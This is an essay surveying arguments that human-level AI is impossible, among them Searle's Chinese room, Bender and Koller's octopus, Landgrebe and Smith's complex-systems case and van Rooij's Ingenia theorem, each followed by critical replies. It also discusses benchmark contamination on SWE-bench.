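Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, revives Dreyfus's argument and applies it to neural networks. He grants that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, handles tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't put into words. But he regards Go as part of an idealised, mathematical world. He argues that computers are not in the human world because they do not grow up, belong to a culture or act. He draws two conclusions about what they will be unable to do.

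The first concerns causes. Petrol prices have risen along with Fjelland's age, but neither causes the other. Correlation is also symmetric, so it cannot show which of two things is the cause. To find out, someone has to change one and see whether the other changes. Fjelland says computers cannot do this, and so cannot handle causal questions.

Another of Fjelland's own examples weakens this argument. Researchers could not ask a group of people to take up smoking and then wait decades for the results, so they compared people who had lung cancer with people who did not. They established that smoking causes lung cancer largely from correlations, and most other people know this only from reading or hearing about it. Computers can also intervene. A programming agent changes a line of code, runs the program and checks whether the fault has gone. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to press keys to discover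 what they do, and Astra can do this more efficiently than a typical person. These are small artificial worlds, but the programs learn about them by intervening, which Fjelland says computers can't do.

He also predicts that computers will not pass a full Turing test. He asked Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual Turing-test competition five times, whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. It answered correctly and added "What's with the dumb questions?" When he asked why the question was dumb, it could not explain, though any child could have.

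Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time, and then say which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instruction, 56% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing. A longer test with expert judges would be harder, but GPT-4.5 passed this one without having a body or a childhood.

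Fjelland also borrows a story from the writer Theodore Roszak, in which a skilled psychiatrist treats patients with nightmares and a terror of being watched. They all get worse because the office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. Fjelland is right that no amount of research on brain chemistry would reveal this. But Roszak gives his readers the missing context in a sentence, and a language model can use that sentence too. If Fjelland means that nothing without a human upbringing could know what the patients' lives are like, he may be right, but that is no longer a prediction about how well a machine would treat them.

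### Finding new uses for things

Some biologists think general intelligence requires something more basic than culture, namely being alive. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue roughly as follows.

1. General intelligence requires finding and exploiting new affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals.
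2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also weigh down paper, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners.
3. An algorithm can only recombine the categories that its designers gave it, either directly or through the way they trained it.
4. So no algorithm can discover a truly new use, and AGI is impossible on any machine equivalent to a Turing machine, including one inside a robot.

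They say organisms escape this limit because an organism constantly builds and repairs itself. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, which gives it goals of its own. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) draws the same contrast. The three authors add that the universe is non-ergodic, so it keeps producing opportunities that never existed before.

They describe a test in which a robot has to open coconuts, and its only tool is an engine block it has been using as a paperweight. Moving about at random, the robot might hit the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it could not tell that these properties matter while the block's position does not, and it would get no sign of progress until a coconut broke. They conclude that the robot would depend on "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

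A robot that depends on luck for an unknown length of time may still succeed. Anything its body can do with an engine block corresponds to some sequence of motor commands, and the program can already issue every such sequence, even though nobody has listed them. Similarly, a program that writes English can describe any use for an engine block that a person can describe in English. So the fourth step does not follow from the third. The remaining problem is finding a good sequence among an enormous number of bad ones, which is a question of tractability and learning.

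Learning can shorten that search a great deal. In 2023 Google DeepMind asked RT-2, a robot controller trained partly on text and images from the web, to pick an object to use as an improvised hammer, and it chose a rock. Roli and colleagues could reply that this was not a real discovery, because the training data already contained the fact that rocks are hard. By that standard, a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block makes no real discovery either, because they already know that hard edges break shells.

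The second step also does not establish that organisms do something uncomputable. Roli and colleagues mention Caledonian crows, which solve problems by improvising with several objects in turn. A detailed simulation of a crow and its surroundings would contain physics and chemistry but no list of possible uses for twigs. The simulated crow should still be able to find any new use that the real one finds, unless some of the physics is uncomputable. The absence of a list does not show that any of the physics is uncomputable.

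*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also makes two arguments about agency. The first is that an AI agent's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, with no contribution from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replied that a language model's weights, the numbers adjusted by training, are such a history. The second is that designers choose what a learning system tries to maximise. That is true, but organisms did not choose their basic needs either, because natural selection set them. None of the usual definitions of AGI requires a machine to choose its own ultimate goals, just as an employee can be intelligent while working on tasks set by someone else.

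A machine that improvised a solution its makers had not foreseen would count against the argument, and some of the clearest cases come from mathematics. Roli and colleagues give mathematical discovery as an example of insight that is not algorithmic. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, on stumbling through dark rooms until he found the light switch. But algorithms produced the proofs and counterexamples of 2026. Roli and colleagues had anticipated such evidence, saying that AI agents can easily fool people by mimicking creativity. They concede that observation might never distinguish a good enough mimic from a real agent, and defend their theory as the better explanation of living things. It may be, but something that never shows in a machine's behavior does not limit AGI.

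### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a language model cannot learn meaning, because its training data contain the form of language and nothing about the intentions behind it. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate by it, and a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. The dispute began in 2018 with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter, as *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts.

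Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can get by with something like "Great job!" But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

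The story contains both a prediction about performance and a claim about meaning, and Guerzhoy treats the two separately. Chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the prediction has failed, like the one about simple sums. One reason is that the octopus has overheard only two people, who had presumably never discussed bears, while a language model has been trained on what hikers, rangers and hunters have written about them.

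Another reply is that the best way to predict text may be to build some model of the things that produced it. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They found that the network's internal activity encoded which squares held which discs. When they altered this encoding, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Othello is far simpler than the world, but the experiment shows that a system can recover some of what produced the symbols from the symbols alone.

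Bender and Koller's claim about meaning is compatible with all this. By their definition, meaning connects language to something outside it, so it is hard to see how any amount of text alone could provide that connection. People do learn about quarks and ancient Rome mainly from words, but they can build on their experience of other things, while the octopus has no experience of land. But the claim does not imply any limit on what a system without meaning could do, so no test of ability could count against it. It also applies less widely than it did in 2020. Guerzhoy notes that Bender and Koller left open whether a system could learn meaning if it also trained on images, or on computer code with the results of running it. The leading models now train on both.

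### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, the most famous argument of this kind, assumes that the program performs perfectly. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose program answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could infer that he had not eaten it. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understands the story, a view Searle calls "strong AI". He does not object to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

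Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols purely by their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain a story and some questions, or that the symbols he passes back by following the rules are answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that he has everything a computer gets from running the program, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

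The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He infers that the system wouldn't either, because it is just a part of him.

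That inference is shaky, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A person's heart may weigh 300 grams, for example, while the person weighs much more. Defenders of the reply can say that the memorised program amounts to a second mind in the same head. Searle finds this absurd, arguing that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. He accuses his critics of assuming that the system understands, but he also assumes that it doesn't, and the thought experiment cannot show which of them is right.

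According to the robot reply, the program would understand if it controlled a robot that could see, walk and hammer nails. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this and is still just matching shapes. He disagrees here with Dreyfus and with Bender and Koller, who all suggest that contact with the world might supply what programs lack.

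Searle also denies that a program would understand Chinese if it simulated every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He argues that a man could reproduce the same pattern of nerve firings by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Searle thinks understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, and that a simulation copies only the formal pattern of the firings. He accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines, and he thinks an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too.

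No behaviour could count against Searle's Chinese room argument, so GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test does not weaken it. Searle wrote in 1980 that two systems could both pass the test while only one of them understood. For the same reason, the argument gives no grounds for predicting that machines will fail. If a program without understanding were bound to give worse answers, the room could not work as Searle describes it. A well-supported theory of how brains produce understanding would count against the argument if it showed that understanding depends on the brain's organisation and not its material, but nobody has such a theory.

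### Performance or understanding

Dreyfus's argument about relevance is almost entirely a prediction about how well programs will perform. The same is true of Fjelland's claims about causes and the Turing test, Roli and colleagues' claim that algorithms cannot improvise, and Bender and Koller's examples of the bear and the sums. If these predictions had held up, they would have been good reasons to expect AI to stay limited. Most have failed or look weak, and physical skill is the main area where the question is still open.

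The Chinese room argument is about whether a program understands, not what it can do. The same is true of Bender and Koller's claim about meaning and Jaeger's about real agency, once their defenders accept that a machine without meaning or agency might behave just as if it had them. These claims may matter a great deal for what people should think of such a machine, or owe to it, but they give no reason to expect AGI to be late or limited.

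## Is the human mind too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think Dreyfus was right about AI but lacked the mathematical arguments to establish it. They take theirs from the theory of complex systems, and conclude in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, let alone a person.

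Both men are materialists who hold that everything, including the mind, obeys the laws of physics, and that mental events are physical events in the brain. So they accept the first premise of the standard case for AGI, and they don't rely on Penrose's claim that some of the brain's physics is uncomputable. They object that nobody can obtain the model a computer would have to run.

### From complex systems to the impossibility of AGI

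The book's main argument, slightly simplified, goes like this.

1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
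6. So nobody can emulate them, and AGI is impossible.

"Complex" is a technical term here. A mechanical watch is complicated, but its parts keep the same functions and a fixed set of equations describes them. Landgrebe and Smith call such a system a logic system, and they count every computer program as one. Energy constantly flows through a complex system, such as an organism or the weather, so it never settles down. Its parts can change what they do, and the range of its possible states changes too.

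Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can partially model complex systems. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a machine's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures some features of the real weather. But they rule out a model that covers the whole system and is good enough to build an AGI from. They mean this to apply to any software that anyone might invent, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

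### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) put more weight on the claim that complex systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all possible cases. Rolling a die is ergodic, because one die rolled a million times and a million dice rolled once each both average about 3.5.

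Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But over a long game a single player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Their wealth therefore shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

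Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners have raised the average to about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

The example shows that an average over many cases can predict a single case very badly. Landgrebe and Smith then discuss machine learning.

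1. Training adjusts a model until it makes few errors on a sample of data.
2. Statistical theory guarantees a similar error rate on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up in the same proportions.
3. People and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, so the situations a model meets later will always include some that its training data did not represent.
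4. Good results in training and testing therefore guarantee nothing about how the model will perform in the world.

But a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. Someone who watched a few hundred rounds of the gamble could work out the two factors and the odds, and would then know that most players go broke. Landgrebe and Smith say the gamble is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. That is reasonable, but then something other than non-ergodicity has to make those systems unlearnable.

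Another simple case shows how non-ergodicity differs from a change in the distribution. Someone picks one of two bent coins, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time, and tosses it forever. The long-run share of heads will be 90% or 10%, not the 50% average over both coins, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet its rules never change, and after a few tosses an observer can usually tell which coin was picked.

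Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) show in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that training a network to predict the next item in a sequence teaches it to work out which source it is facing from what it has seen so far, because it needs to do this to predict as well as possible. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from artificial sources, including non-ergodic ones. The networks' errors fell as they saw more of each sequence, and came to match the curve the mathematics predicts. This answers only part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because the result covers sources like those in the training data and they are worried about new ones.

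For new sources, the conclusion in step 4 is correct but weak, because having no guarantee of success doesn't make failure certain. Most people who learned to drive in a quiet village can cope with the traffic in Naples, even though their training doesn't guarantee it.

### Two theoretical objections

People often use the universal approximation theorem, proved in 1989, to argue that neural networks could be intelligent. According to the theorem, a network with a single layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded range of inputs, if the layer is large enough. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a system perceives to what it does, some network can produce it.

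Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows that a suitable network exists but doesn't guarantee that training on finite data will find it. They also say that it covers fixed functions over a bounded range, whereas in the world new kinds of input keep appearing and the right response keeps changing.

The point about training is correct and is the more important of the two. The other point is less convincing because the input can include the history. The right answer to "Is it safe to cross?" changes from minute to minute, but the rule for working it out from what one can see and remember may stay the same. People's senses also provide only a bounded range of signals.

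The other objection is that a computer could simulate a brain, as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle implies. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture, supported only by very incomplete physical models of nature. Even if it is true, they add, a simulation needs the brain's equations and starting state. That means describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has this description or could make the measurements. They also argue that even an exact simulation would follow only one course of events, so it could not predict an open environment.

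They are surely right that nobody will measure every particle in a brain. But a useful simulation could probably leave out most of that detail, since people keep their abilities while the molecules in their nerve cells move about at random. Nobody knows how much it could leave out. The simulation also wouldn't need to match what the original person would have done to count as AGI. If a simulated mathematician proved new theorems, it wouldn't matter whether the original mathematician would have proved the same ones. Similarly, a weather model can produce realistic hurricanes even though it can't predict where a particular hurricane will be in a month.

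This reply also makes their claim weaker than it first appears. They deny claiming that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known, and they describe their position as "the in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". That would make AGI infeasible in practice but not impossible in principle.

### Practical and mathematical impossibility

The book makes the stronger claim that AGI is impossible for "a priori reasons of mathematics", and compares this to Turing's result that no program can always determine whether other programs will stop. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that the book contains no proof like Turing's.

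Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, separates two meanings of "cannot": that no currently known method can model complex systems, and that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith go through the existing types of model and argue that each falls short, which supports at most the first meaning. To support the second, they say that a new method would require discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never be possible. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either.

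He also rejects the comparison with perpetual motion. A perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics, but nobody has identified a law that AGI would break. Landgrebe and Smith's materialism further weakens the comparison, because they agree that human brains are physical systems with general intelligence, whereas no perpetual motion machine exists.

Rapaport's other main objection is that the book demands a perfect model. This is a little unfair, since the book requires an adequate one, meaning one that meets the requirements of the job. But some of those requirements are very strict. For self-driving cars, for example, it requires the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport points out that human drivers aren't that reliable either, and suggests asking whether the cars would have fewer serious accidents. Similarly, an AGI only needs to fall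 within the range of human ability, and people also misunderstand puns and respond badly in emergencies.

Engineers often build things that they can't fully analyse. Rapaport gives the example of steam engines. Aircraft designers use approximate models of turbulence, which is one of Landgrebe and Smith's main examples of a phenomenon that mathematics can't adequately describe. A program can also learn to predict a complex system from past data. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on 39 years of weather records, made ten-day forecasts that were more accurate than the leading conventional system's on most measures. It can't predict the weather months ahead, but it shows that a partial model of a complex system can do a particular job very well.

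### Whether AGI has to copy a brain

The book's second premise is that engineers can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain and nervous system. This doesn't follow from the book's own definition of AGI, which also includes any AI that copes with problems in the human world about as well as people do. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a model of his brain, and developers train language models on text and images, not on recordings of nerve cells. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers.

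Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper depends less on this premise. They argue that a machine would need models that work in an open-ended, non-ergodic world, and that nobody will ever obtain such models, whether by writing equations or by training networks. This argument is better because it applies to an AGI of any design.

This argument also seems to apply to people. They learn from limited experience and then face situations outside it, and no theorem guarantees that they will succeed. If the lack of a guarantee ruled out general intelligence, people wouldn't have it. Rapaport makes a related point that models of the world, whether in people's heads or in computers, leave out most of what is there. They have to, because a person who tried to take in every detail of a busy street would be unable to cross it.

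Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they say the human brain has this ability. But they also say the brain is a physical system. If so, at least one physical system can cope with new situations even though its evolution and experience involved only old ones. They need a further reason to think a program couldn't do the same.

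They reason that intelligence requires all of the brain's complex activity. Their evidence is that brain disease and intoxicating drugs impair thinking even when they disrupt only part of the brain. But this shows only that the brain, as it is built, depends on those parts. An intelligent machine may not need them, just as an aeroplane can fly without the wing muscles a bird needs.

### Conversation as a test case

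An earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019), contains a prediction that is easier to test. Landgrebe and Smith argued that an AGI would have to converse with people on an open-ended range of topics, without people having to make a special effort because they were talking to a machine. They said that no computer could ever do this in full generality, and gave three reasons.

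- Conversation lacks the Markov property, meaning that what comes next depends on more than the immediately preceding state. They thought that no known type of mathematical model could handle a process like this.
- Conversations vary as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough of them to train a machine.
- Much of what people mean goes unsaid, so a machine could not learn the right interpretations from the words alone.

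The lack of the Markov property is not a serious obstacle for language models, because they can take the whole conversation so far as input. One artificial source used by Riechers and colleagues always produces an even number of 1s between consecutive 0s. Runs of 1s can be arbitrarily long, so no fixed number of preceding symbols is always enough to predict the next one. Their transformers still learned to predict this source about as well as any predictor could.

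Variety alone doesn't make a task unlearnable either. There are almost 10²⁰ ways to pair one ten-digit number with another, yet children learn to add any pair after practising on a tiny fraction of them. Whether a task can be learned depends on how much its cases have in common, and conversations seem to have more in common than Landgrebe and Smith expected. What people leave unsaid also seems learnable, because writers often spell out what others take for granted.

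GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test is limited evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction. The median conversation in Jones and Bergen's experiments had eight messages and lasted about four minutes. When the researchers told the model to pass as human but didn't describe a persona for it to adopt, judges took it for the person only 36% of the time. Judges were most likely to catch a machine when they said something strange or used known tricks for confusing language models. These results don't show that GPT-4.5 has fully mastered conversation. But in 2019 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nothing close to an emulation of dialogue existed, and they thought the reasons were mathematical and permanent. People now discuss almost any subject with chatbots in ordinary language.

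### The case against benchmarks

Defenders of AGI often cite rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith argue that many of these scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, which measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source Python software. Automatic tests hidden from the model check whether each fix works. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these problems that software engineers had checked, and by early 2026 the best models were solving about 80% of them.

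OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 problems make up about a sixth of the benchmark. In most of them, the tests rejected correct work. One set of tests, for instance, required a function name that the problem description didn't mention. Such errors make models look less capable than they are, so the flaws don't help Landgrebe and Smith's case.

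The company's other finding does support it. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, so the models had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one task, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's release notes.

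Landgrebe and Smith contrast the high scores on SWE-bench Verified with the 23% or so that leading models scored at launch on SWE-bench Pro, which its makers designed to limit this kind of leak. They acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also longer and harder, which explains part of the gap. But according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

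That figure is not reliable either. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it no longer recommends the benchmark. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, perhaps because their tests check too little. Leaked answers may also have raised the scores, though OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorisation than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. The models very probably improved a great deal, but the scores are a poor measure of how much.

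Landgrebe and Smith find similar problems with other benchmarks. On some multiple-choice tests, commercial models could guess the wrong options that researchers had hidden, which suggests that they had already seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They say that the failures of benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence but do not show that it is impossible.

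This criticism doesn't apply to the proofs and counterexamples of 2026, because AI systems can't have memorised answers to mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. These results also count against the same paper's prediction that tests with constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text "that are absent from their training material". No training data contained the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, as a logic system does, and that their thesis concerns open environments.

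The evidence on open environments is more mixed. Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless taxis since 2020, first around Phoenix and later in several other American cities, and city traffic is about as open-ended as everyday environments get. But Waymo limits the cars to areas it has mapped in detail, and its staff advise them remotely when they get stuck. GPT-6 Astra's score of 41.4% on office-like tasks fits Landgrebe and Smith's view better, but only if later models do not improve much on it.

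## Has it been proved that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data?

Rapaport complained that Landgrebe and Smith had no proof. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, offer one with four colleagues in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They set out to prove that creating a human-like mind by machine learning is intractable. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so their argument doesn't depend on a soul, a body or uncomputable physics.

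### The engineer with perfect data

The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who trains an AI on records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia has advantages no real engineer has. The records contain no errors or bias, every learning method anyone will ever invent is available for free, and a suitable program certainly exists.

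Van Rooij and colleagues call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n zeros and ones, and a behaviour is another such string. Records come from a probability distribution D. The behaviours that a person might display in situation s form a set Bₛ, which is part of the set B of all possible behaviours. Ingenia can draw records from D, and has a limit K on the length of the finished program, which represents the available memory. The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

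Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do in a situation drawn from D. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the score of a program that picks behaviours at random, and ε(n) is a small margin, so A only has to do slightly better than random choice. Ingenia only has to succeed with some small probability δ(n).

Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get longer, as long as they eventually stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose that situations are 100 bits long, and that 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each. Choosing at random then scores 1%. If ε and δ are both 1/n, Ingenia needs a program that scores 2%, and only one training run in a hundred has to produce one. If they are 1/n³, a score of 1.0001% is enough.

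The Ingenia theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable even with all this help. No method can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

### How the proof works

Van Rooij and colleagues show by reduction that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also provide a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem they take to be intractable.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, each record pairs a string of n bits with a single bit, 0 or 1. There is a limit k on the length of programs, and a promise that one of two things is true:

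- Some efficient program of length at most k always gives the right bit.
- No program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 100 and c = 0.1, the second case allows an advantage over coin-tossing of about one in 10¹⁹. The problem is to work out which case applies. This is hard, even though a perfect program and a useless one are so different, because the solver sees only the records and would have to find the program.

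Suppose someone has a fast method M for AI-by-Learning, with n = 100 and both margins equal to 1/n. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance like this.

1. Treat the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, and set K equal to k. One of the two possible behaviours is right each time, so random choice scores 50%.
2. Run M a thousand times on fresh records.
3. Test each program that M produces on a million new records, and keep the best score.
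4. If the best score is above 50.5%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run has at least a 1% chance of producing a program with a true score of 51% or more, so the chance that all thousand fail is less than one in 20,000. If no useful program exists, no score will get near 50.5%. The answer is almost certainly right, and the time needed grows only polynomially with n. If Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, M cannot exist.

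In the 2022 paper *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Calling it intractable therefore requires an unproved assumption. P ≠ NP is not quite enough, because Hirahara's proof uses random choices. We have to assume that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly even by programs that make random choices and occasionally err (NP ⊄ BPP). Most experts believe this too.

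Hirahara's proof is less relevant to AI than it looks. In the hard cases, a perfect program, if one exists, computes a parity rule, which picks out some of the n positions and gives the answer 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1. Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations, quickly finds a rule that fits the records, so the hard part is deciding whether a very short program can express such a rule.

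But a list of the chosen positions needs only n bits. If the limit k were comfortably above n, the problem would be easy, because Gaussian elimination would find a short enough program whenever one existed. So in the hard cases, k must be at most roughly the length of one situation. A language model, by contrast, takes up far more memory than any text its users give it. Van Rooij and colleagues could instead rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, which also imply that some rules are unlearnable, even without such a tight limit on program length. Their argument would still have a more basic problem with the distribution D.

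### The claim that existing systems are decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues consider it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, or even like one whole capacity such as language. They argue that building the capacities separately wouldn't help, because combining them would be intractable. They call existing systems "decoys", which look human but go wrong in exponentially many situations. In their view, anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

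In a press release carried by ScienceBlog, van Rooij gave the example of a conversation that suddenly depends on something a person learned half a lifetime ago, which people handle easily. Guest added that natural resources would run out long before machine learning produced an AGI that could do the same.

Both returned to the subject in June 2026. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, warn psychologists not to use AI systems in place of human participants, and write that the sun will die before machine learning creates AGI. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that no amount of training will bring AI systems close to human-level cognition. Guest points out that tide tables predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. A system that predicts what people do may likewise explain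 nothing about why they do it, which is a good reason for psychologists to be careful and doesn't depend on the theorem.

The claim about decoys can be checked, because the theorem sets an exact standard. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". Suppose that the situations are questions people type, and the behaviours are strings of 100 characters, padded with blanks where needed. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so a program that picks one at random practically never gives a human-like reply. A program that always replies "I'm not sure" says what a person might say to a fair share of questions, however long they are, so it beats chance by far more than the theorem requires.

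Nobody would call that program an AGI, and chatbots do much better. So the standard is too low to be a good test of intelligence, and ordinary conversation is not one of the cases that make AI-by-Learning hard.

### Human behaviour is one distribution among many

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains what went wrong in the proof. The journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published this critique in 2026.

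When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. But in the reduction, M has to work on any distribution that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and this can be any distribution a fast program can generate. In their appendix, they require M to learn "regardless of the distribution". A method that learned human behaviour but failed on some of the other distributions would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof doesn't rule it out.

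The proof shows, given the assumption about NP, that no fast method can learn every rule that a short, efficient program can follow. Computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984.

Guerzhoy shows that the original argument, if it worked, would also apply to tasks that computers can already learn. If we replace the situations with photographs and the behaviours with labels such as "tabby cat", every step of the proof still holds, because none of them uses any fact about people. The proof would then imply that it is intractable to learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition. But neural networks have done this well since 2012. Even if that success were luck on a task that really is intractable, the argument would also apply to a task that is certainly easy, which Guerzhoy gives as a second example.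 The task is to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

To see how much depends on the distribution, take a million greyscale images of 100 pixels each, and label them in two ways.

In the first dataset, the label is 1 if the average brightness is at least 128, and 0 otherwise. Raising one pixel by one unit changes the average by only 0.01, which rarely changes the label. Similar images nearly always have the same label, so each example is evidence about many others. A simple learner that gives every pixel a weight, and adjusts the weights after each mistake, will soon classify most new images correctly.

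The second dataset has the same images but a different rule. For each image, a program combines the pixels with the same secret key of 256 random bits, puts the result through a cryptographic hash function, and uses the first bit of the output as the label. The hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that raising one pixel by one unit changes the label about half the time. The million examples therefore don't help the learner label any other image, and its score on new images stays at about 50%. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many to try. A learning method that did noticeably better than guessing would break the cryptography.

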